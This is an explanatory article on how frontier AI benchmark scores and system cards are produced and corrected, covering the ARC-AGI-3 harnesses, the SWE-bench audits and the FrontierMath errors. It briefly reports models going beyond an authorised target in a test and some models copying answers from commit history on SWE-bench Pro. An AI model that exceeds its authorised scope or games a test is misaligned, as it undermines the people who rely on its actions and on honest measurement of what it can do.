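# How evaluation practice and system documentation shape what is known about frontier AI models

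## What a published result about an AI model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 are examples from 2026. The companies that build such models rarely let outsiders inspect their internals, so what the public knows about them comes from scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), documents that developers publish around a release, tests by outside bodies, incident reports and legal filings. All of this evidence can change. Benchmark makers correct their tasks and recalculate old scores, developers edit their documents after release, and access to a model can widen or narrow within weeks.

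Readers see much of this evidence as a model's name next to a percentage. The percentage is a result for the whole measurement setup: the exact version of the model, the software around it, how much reasoning it may do, its safeguards, the tasks, the number of tries and the grading method. Changing one of these can affect a score more than switching to the next generation of models.

### The parts of a measurement setup

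A model changes during training, and its developer saves versions, called snapshots, along the way. Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from the final snapshots, but some of the biological-risk results do not. The experts who probed the model for dangerous help used an earlier version, from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final one, though it expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar".

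Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also show how much safeguards affect a score. Both have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable 5 adds classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier detects such a request in the chat application, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, in a process called fallback. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Results also depend on how a tester reaches the model. Anthropic's programming interface blocks such requests by default instead of rerouting them, so a tester who uses it gets a refusal to a question that the chat application would answer.

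Comparisons between models can hide a difference in test conditions. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported that the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. In that sentence, OpenAI states the condition only for Sol. Readers need to know whether both models ran without safeguards before they attribute the whole gap to Astra's training.

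A score depends on the number of attempts allowed, which is easy to overlook. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, relayed Astra's score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on one try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.70, the chance of success within four tries is 99.2%, so a model that fails 30% of single tries could get the same score as one that rarely fails.

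A person or a program must then decide what counts as success. Software can check an exact answer, but open-ended work needs a judge. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, independent specialists graded the protocols that teams had produced with Mythos 5. For a set of hypothetical attack scenarios, the experts who had guided the model graded the results themselves and found them largely feasible. Self-grading is weaker evidence because the graders helped produce the work.

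The remaining two parts are the effort level, which sets how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Both matter a good deal for Astra.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, builds tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model must find out everything else, including the rules and the goal, by acting.

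The 135 games include a public set of 25 that anyone can play. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its own competition. Official scores for frontier models come from the semi-private set.

Finishing a level is not enough for a high score, because the score depends on the number of moves. At launch, ARC Prize calculated it for each level as

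score = min(1, *h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* the number that the second-best human tester took. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final figure is the average over all games. ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions.

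The benchmark is usually cited with the claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments." This means that at least two of roughly ten testers completed each game, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives a score for each effort level. Each run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, and the run with the Provider Adapter cost less at every level.

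| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the Provider Adapter, it also retains its hidden reasoning, and when the conversation grows long, a procedure called compaction condenses the earlier part. OpenAI built both features for its own models. The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort level did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

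OpenAI had documented the mechanism five weeks earlier in Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes).

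ARC Prize treats the Standard figure, 62.7%, as the "apples-to-apples" one for comparing models from different companies, because every model uses the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well Astra performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

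People still disagree about which harness is fairer. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to think with their earlier reasoning in view, so it recommends that evaluations keep that reasoning in view too. The recommendation suits OpenAI, but it is also reasonable, because an identical interface can still handicap some models more than others, depending on how developers trained them. The configuration on sale is the relevant one for buyers. But if each developer can use its own harness, a ranking compares the harnesses as well as the models.

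Before launch, ARC Prize tested the danger by hiring researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games and then running those harnesses on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a purpose-built harness and 97.1% with it; in another, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such engineering do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and it kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard. Retained reasoning differs from these harnesses because it contains no strategy for any game and any developer can switch it on. ARC Prize now reports both conditions, with labels.

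Neither score settled some readers' claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

### How the scoring rule changed

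When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored zero.

The following month, on 14 April, ARC Prize changed its scoring rule, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The human baseline on each level moved from the second-best tester to the median tester, and the most a model could earn on a level rose from 100% to 115% of the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, however well the player did afterwards. Also, a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still ended below 100%.

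Suppose the second-best tester finished a level in 10 actions, the median tester in 20, and a model in 40. For the same play, the model scores (10/40)², or about 6%, under the old baseline, which uses the second-best tester, and (20/40)², or 25%, under the new one, which uses the median. ARC Prize put the overall effect on scores at half a percentage point for both humans and AI, which is small in general but larger than any score on the launch table.

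ARC Prize also issued new versions of 15 public games when it changed the formula on 14 April, so public scores from before and after that date may differ in both the games and the formula. A version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April still describes the old rule and gives the launch scores above, so anyone who relies on it alone will use an outdated formula. While every model scored below 1%, neither the order of the top three nor the choice of baseline meant much. The baseline mattered much more by September, when ARC Prize reported that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among testers who completed the level, whereas the March rule used the second-best tester.

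### Saturation, contamination and sampling noise

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on three tests: ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, at 100%, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 98%. The ARC-AGI-3 claim holds in only one harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum, so the same games can still separate models there. A benchmark can also be too hard to tell models apart. In March, all the models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which showed that they were bad at it but very little about which was better.

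Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. ARC Prize's paper describes a subtler way to get a high score, in which a developer generates millions of puzzles that resemble the test, has a model solve them, and trains on the verified solutions. This gives the model extensive practice on that kind of puzzle without leaking any test questions.

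ARC Prize believes that this happened, by accident or by design, to the two earlier versions of its benchmark, and its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are grids of integers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those integers. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. Many of the puzzles are public, so the line is not evidence that the private ones had leaked, and it cannot show how much of the score came from practice.

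Under ARC Prize's testing policy, developers must agree not to retain the semi-private games that pass through their systems, and new versions of the benchmark replace exposed ones roughly every year. ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private games have become too familiar. Interpreting that gap requires knowing which set was harder to begin with, but ARC Prize describes the private games as much harder in its paper and the public games as harder in its policy. Sol scored 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones in the official harness, which is consistent with the paper.

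Sampling noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. If a model gets 80% of the tasks right, and the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

- On 50 tasks the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 69% to 91%.
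- On 500 tasks it is 1.8 points, and the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Using ten times as many tasks only narrows the interval to about a third of its width. Two models that score 80% and 70% on 50 tasks could easily be equally good, although comparing their results task by task can detect smaller differences than the separate intervals suggest. The formula does not apply directly to ARC-AGI-3, which gives partial credit, but each of the 55 games in its semi-private set is worth up to 1.8 points. Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort differ by less than the value of one game.

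Noise also comes from the model, which may play differently on a second run. ARC Prize tests once rather than averaging several runs. That is understandable given the prices, since every Astra run in the table exceeded the $10,000 limit per run that ARC Prize's policy still states. But it makes some results hard to interpret, such as the Standard score for no reasoning effort, which is twice the score for low effort. OpenAI edited several figures in its launch table for Astra after publication. According to TNW, it told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Outsiders can check that only if they know how large a test is. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked in Astra's system card for details of an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and found that OpenAI had not even given the number of questions.

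### Model cards, system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Details of this kind belong in the documents that accompany a model. The oldest type is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a paper written with image and language classifiers in mind. They wanted anyone who released a trained model to state what it was for, how they had tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people, for instance by age, sex or skin type. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of their template: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The whole card was meant to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial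 intelligence models* (2021).

System cards developed from the same idea into a different kind of document. A system card describes a new model, or a few related ones, and the accompanying safeguards. Developers publish it around the time of release, and it covers capabilities, dangerous uses, behaviour under test and the work of outside testers. The word "system" fits cases like Fable 5, where the user deals with a model, a set of classifiers and a second model in reserve.

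A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, applied across its models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and applied the matching protections, including classifiers and security against theft of the model's weights. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

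The fourth type, the risk report, is the one readers most often confuse with a system card. Anthropic explains the difference in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. A risk report covers all of Anthropic's models and safeguards at the time of publication and assesses the total risk. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly, but not with every model. A system card comes with each major release and discusses whether and how the new model changes the latest risk assessment. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of any model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

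A system card often relies on earlier documents, so a single card may give only the latest part of an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) starts from the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5's alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) as very low. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers back to an August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic expressed greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

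### Three ways in which knowledge changes

A published figure or judgement may change because of a change in the model, the measurement, or access to the evidence. These causes call for different responses, and ARC-AGI-3 provides an example of each cause.

Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% on the same games with the same harness, so the difference reflects the change of model. A model can also change after release without getting a new name. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the model's card because it had replaced the safeguard against using the model to build competing systems. The new version of the safeguard falls back to an Opus model, so a test of the original described something users could no longer encounter.

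Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% because the measurement changed, while the model stayed the same. The same is true of any gains from the new scoring rule in April. Someone who plots scores over time and misses such a change will mistake it for progress in the model, or will attribute an old weakness of the harness to the model.

Changes in access can change what people know about a model, even when the model and the test stay the same. In April ARC Prize released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games, which let outsiders study how far an ordinary player gets. Access can also shrink. When the Norwegian research centre Simula published its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, both models were closed down, so nobody outside could check the system card's figures against them at the time.

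## Benchmark scores, and what happens when a benchmark is corrected or retired

Researchers usually release a benchmark while leading models still fail most of it. Developers then quote it in launch announcements, scores climb, and the remaining failures begin to look like faults in the tasks. If a check confirms this, the benchmark's makers can correct the tasks, or developers can stop using the test. Either way, the old scores stay in circulation. Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, reached this stage in 2026.

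### How SWE-bench Verified grades code

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, builds its tasks from issues (bug reports or feature requests) that programmers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Two groups of tests then check the patch. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

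The programmers who made the original repair wrote the tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. OpenAI tried to remove these cases in 2024. It had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in launch announcements.

SWE-bench Verified scores have not always covered the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and tracks benchmarks, notes on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI's result for GPT-5 used 477 tasks and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 489. Epoch itself uses 484 of the 500, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It calculates that leaving them out could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, but expects a far smaller effect.

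Changes to Epoch's own harness made more difference. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph, so the same model could have a higher score in March than in January on the same tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

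In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description never mentions. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description does not give that name. A model that solves the problem but names the function something else can fail with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check functionality beyond what the description covers. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a single fix for three issues. The description includes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

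OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went, while another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed. On some tasks, each of the three reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini gave details of both when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected, so scores can't be adjusted for contamination.

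Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model with no memory of Django's history could have fixed the bug just as well and still failed the task.

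### What a score above 84% can mean

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them and every other task were sound, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Newer models have scored well above that, according to figures R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards. Subtracting 418 from the number of tasks a model passed gives the minimum number of faulty tasks it must have passed. For example, a model that scored 95% passed 475 tasks, and at least 57 of them were faulty.

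| Model | Score on Verified | Faulty tasks passed, at least (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 |

The 83.6% was not a true ceiling, because a model could still pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a patch that happens to use the expected name can pass an overly strict test. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Their tests can be passed, but they may be too lenient, or they may fit the way o3 usually writes patches and reject a sound patch from another company's model.

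High scores could have an innocent explanation. A more capable model may be better at inferring from the surrounding code what the original programmer would have named a function, which is a useful skill but a different one from fixing the bug. The auditors may also have been wrong to judge a task impossible. Alternatively, the models may have memorized the answers.

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether the model had memorised benchmark solutions. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, by the GitHub user hugobowne, a Claude model compares each patch with the human one and estimates the probability that Mythos Preview memorised it. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not. Anthropic then filtered out the suspect tasks, and the model's gains remained at every threshold,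 according to the same user's *Section 6*. This makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for the gains, but it is weaker evidence against partial recall. A model that remembers only the name `get_annotation` can write the rest of the patch itself, and the result will look original.

The jump from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% surprised people who followed the benchmark closely. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

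Passing the tests also does not guarantee good code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. Those three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, along with the original human patches, and METR concluded that they would reject many of the patches that pass. The study shows that the grading can err in a model's favour as well as against it, but not how often maintainers would reject a patch by Mythos 5, because all five models are older than those in the table.

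A score of 95% is still good evidence that a model can fix most bugs of this kind in these projects. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar code, especially since 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, according to CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained*. The half-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't reflect a difference in ability, because the two share the same weights.

### SWE-bench Pro, from recommendation to retraction

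OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after its audit and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had built Pro to avoid several known weaknesses. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* says these include contamination, narrow task selection and unreliable test environments. It also criticizes other benchmarks for often removing ambiguous issues, which real developers have to deal with. That objection is fair, but ambiguous issues are hard to grade automatically because they have several reasonable solutions and the tests may accept only one.

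SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from private code, according to Verdent's *What Is SWE-bench Pro*. In February, OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete human patch. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

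The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI published a second audit on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

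Some of the faults resemble those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests that check too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

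Lenient tests cannot explain all of the leading model's passes on broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed all of the roughly 69 tasks with lenient tests, it also passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests or inadequate instructions. With the agents' lower counts, that minimum is 26. As with Verified, either the model inferred or remembered unstated requirements, or some of these tasks are less broken than the reviewers thought.

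In the audit, the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. If OpenAI had included some unflagged tasks, it could have measured how often engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed. Without that comparison, the 30% figure could be too high or too low.

### Can a competitor audit the test?

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, and when it retracted its support for Pro, it cast doubt on a ranking in which it trailed its main rival. R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. But both audits also exposed OpenAI's own misjudgements, because it had helped create Verified and had publicly endorsed Pro. Its clearest example of contamination was its own GPT-5.2, and it described individual faults that anyone can look up in the public tasks.

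Outside evidence also supports the case against both tests, though it is less precise. Epoch now labels Verified "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. The main independent evidence on Pro comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models. It removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history, which recorded later changes to the code.

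When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the rankings in the index changed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. This large gap suggests that Pro was measuring something different from the other tests. It also shows how much a developer can gain when someone else removes a test.

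A fault in the test environment lets models copy from the commit history, but testers can prevent this. In its runs of Verified, Epoch deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. Overly strict tests and exposure in training are harder to deal with. The evidence that Pro has serious faults is good, but the 30% figure depends on OpenAI.

New scores kept appearing after the retraction. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists later Anthropic scores of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the Opus 5.5 score covers the public tasks, which Anthropic did not specify, the model passed at least 175 of the 249 tasks that the engineers had called broken. Alibaba's Qwen team corrected the problematic tasks and reran models on its own version. The developer Ornith counts a solution as wrong if the model cheated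 to get it. All these scores appear in one ranking under one name, although they come from different tests.

### FrontierMath and its corrected version

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark instead of retiring it. The benchmark consists of original and mostly unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks it. Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit, so a model that solves a problem correctly gets nothing if the stored answer is wrong.

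Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate in FrontierMath rose as models improved. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The final count in June was 42%. The errors were probably discovered late because a wrong answer key looks just like a hard problem when models fail nearly everything. Stronger models made the errors easier to notice and then helped to find them.

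According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, two of which are public and do not count towards the main score.

Before this overhaul, Epoch had corrected old scores one problem at a time. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. It updated the scores of five OpenAI models or settings to credit answers it had marked wrong. On a set of 48 private problems, each problem is worth about two percentage points. The new version required more work because models had to be rerun on the changed problems. Epoch kept the old version available separately and reran only a selection of notable models, according to Backlist's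 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Many older models therefore have a score only on the first version.

The Tier 4 scores below come from Epoch's reports and the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which the software company Vellum reproduces. OpenAI's announcement rounds Astra's 97.6% to 98%. The counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of private problems.

| Model | Version | Score | Problems solved |
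|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | v2 | 73.2% | 30 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The difference between Tier 4's early scores and Astra's 97.6% reflects both progress in the models and changes to the test. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original problems. If the faults had made all 19 impossible to get right, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the first version. The testing conditions also changed. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff ran GPT-5 Pro by hand in its web application, with web search on, and graded the answers themselves. Epoch's standard procedure for the current version gives a model Python and up to a million tokens per problem.

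The correction could matter even more on Tiers 1–3, where it affected 128 of 300 problems and left 172, or 57%, that were sound from the start. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 50% on the old version. If no faulty problem could earn a point, the model had already solved about 87% of the sound ones, which matches Fable 5's score of 87% on the corrected version. The true gap between the two models is probably larger, since some faulty problems may still have accepted the right answer. But the calculation shows that a test can look half unsolved when few of its solvable problems remain. Only running the same model on both versions can separate the effect of the correction from improvement in the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed similar, so the correction did more to distort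 the trend in scores than the order of the models.

A separate concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, on the old version, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 to check for overfitting, which would make a model do better on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the withheld ones. On Tiers 1–3 it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Epoch did not consider either difference statistically significant. These checks are reassuring about the models Epoch ran them on, but the comparison can't reveal much about Astra, which solved 40 of 41 problems and so missed at most one in either group.

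For its next benchmark, Epoch chose problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 open conjectures on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This avoids errors in an answer key and leaves no known solutions to memorise, although someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Each of the five models tested had a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that the choice of problems reflects one mathematician's taste. Published proofs can also end up in the training data of later models, which limits how long the benchmark will be useful.

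### Research on the quality of benchmarks

The faults in these three tests fit the findings of *BetterBench*, a 2024 study that assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and the research literature. It found large differences in quality, including among widely used tests. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* (2024), adds that most benchmarks scored best on design and worst on implementation. SWE-bench is an example of this pattern, since using real repairs to test programmers is a sound idea and most of the trouble came from the details of the tests.

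Benchmark makers can respond to errors and saturation by cleaning a test or replacing it with a harder one. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how both happened to MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU-Redux identified faulty questions in the original test. MMLU-Pro removed trivial and faulty questions, added harder ones, and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. The extra options alone lower the score expected by guessing from 25% to 10%, so MMLU-Pro scores are not directly comparable with MMLU scores, despite the name.

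Fresh questions can show how much an old test overstates a model's ability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks could also be harder, and a perfect score on the old test gives no indication of how much harder.

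### Repair, retirement and continuity

Whether a benchmark stays in use depends on more than its error rate. OpenAI abandoned Verified when it knew of faults in about 16% of the tasks, and Pro at about 30%, while FrontierMath stayed in use with faults in 42% of its problems. FrontierMath was easier to save because a mathematician can correct a wrong answer and most of the problems had never been public. Repairing the tests in Verified would not remove the contamination, because a model cannot easily unlearn solutions that have been on the internet for years.

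The strongest reason to retire a flawed test is that people act on the scores. OpenAI uses coding results in decisions about safety and release. Developers who compete on such a test also have an incentive to train models to guess what the hidden tests check, which doesn't help the people who use the code. A test with 82 doubtful tasks out of 500 also cannot rank leading models that are only a point or two apart. OpenAI limited its verdict to frontier models at current levels of performance. The same test could still separate two weaker models that score 30% and 50%.

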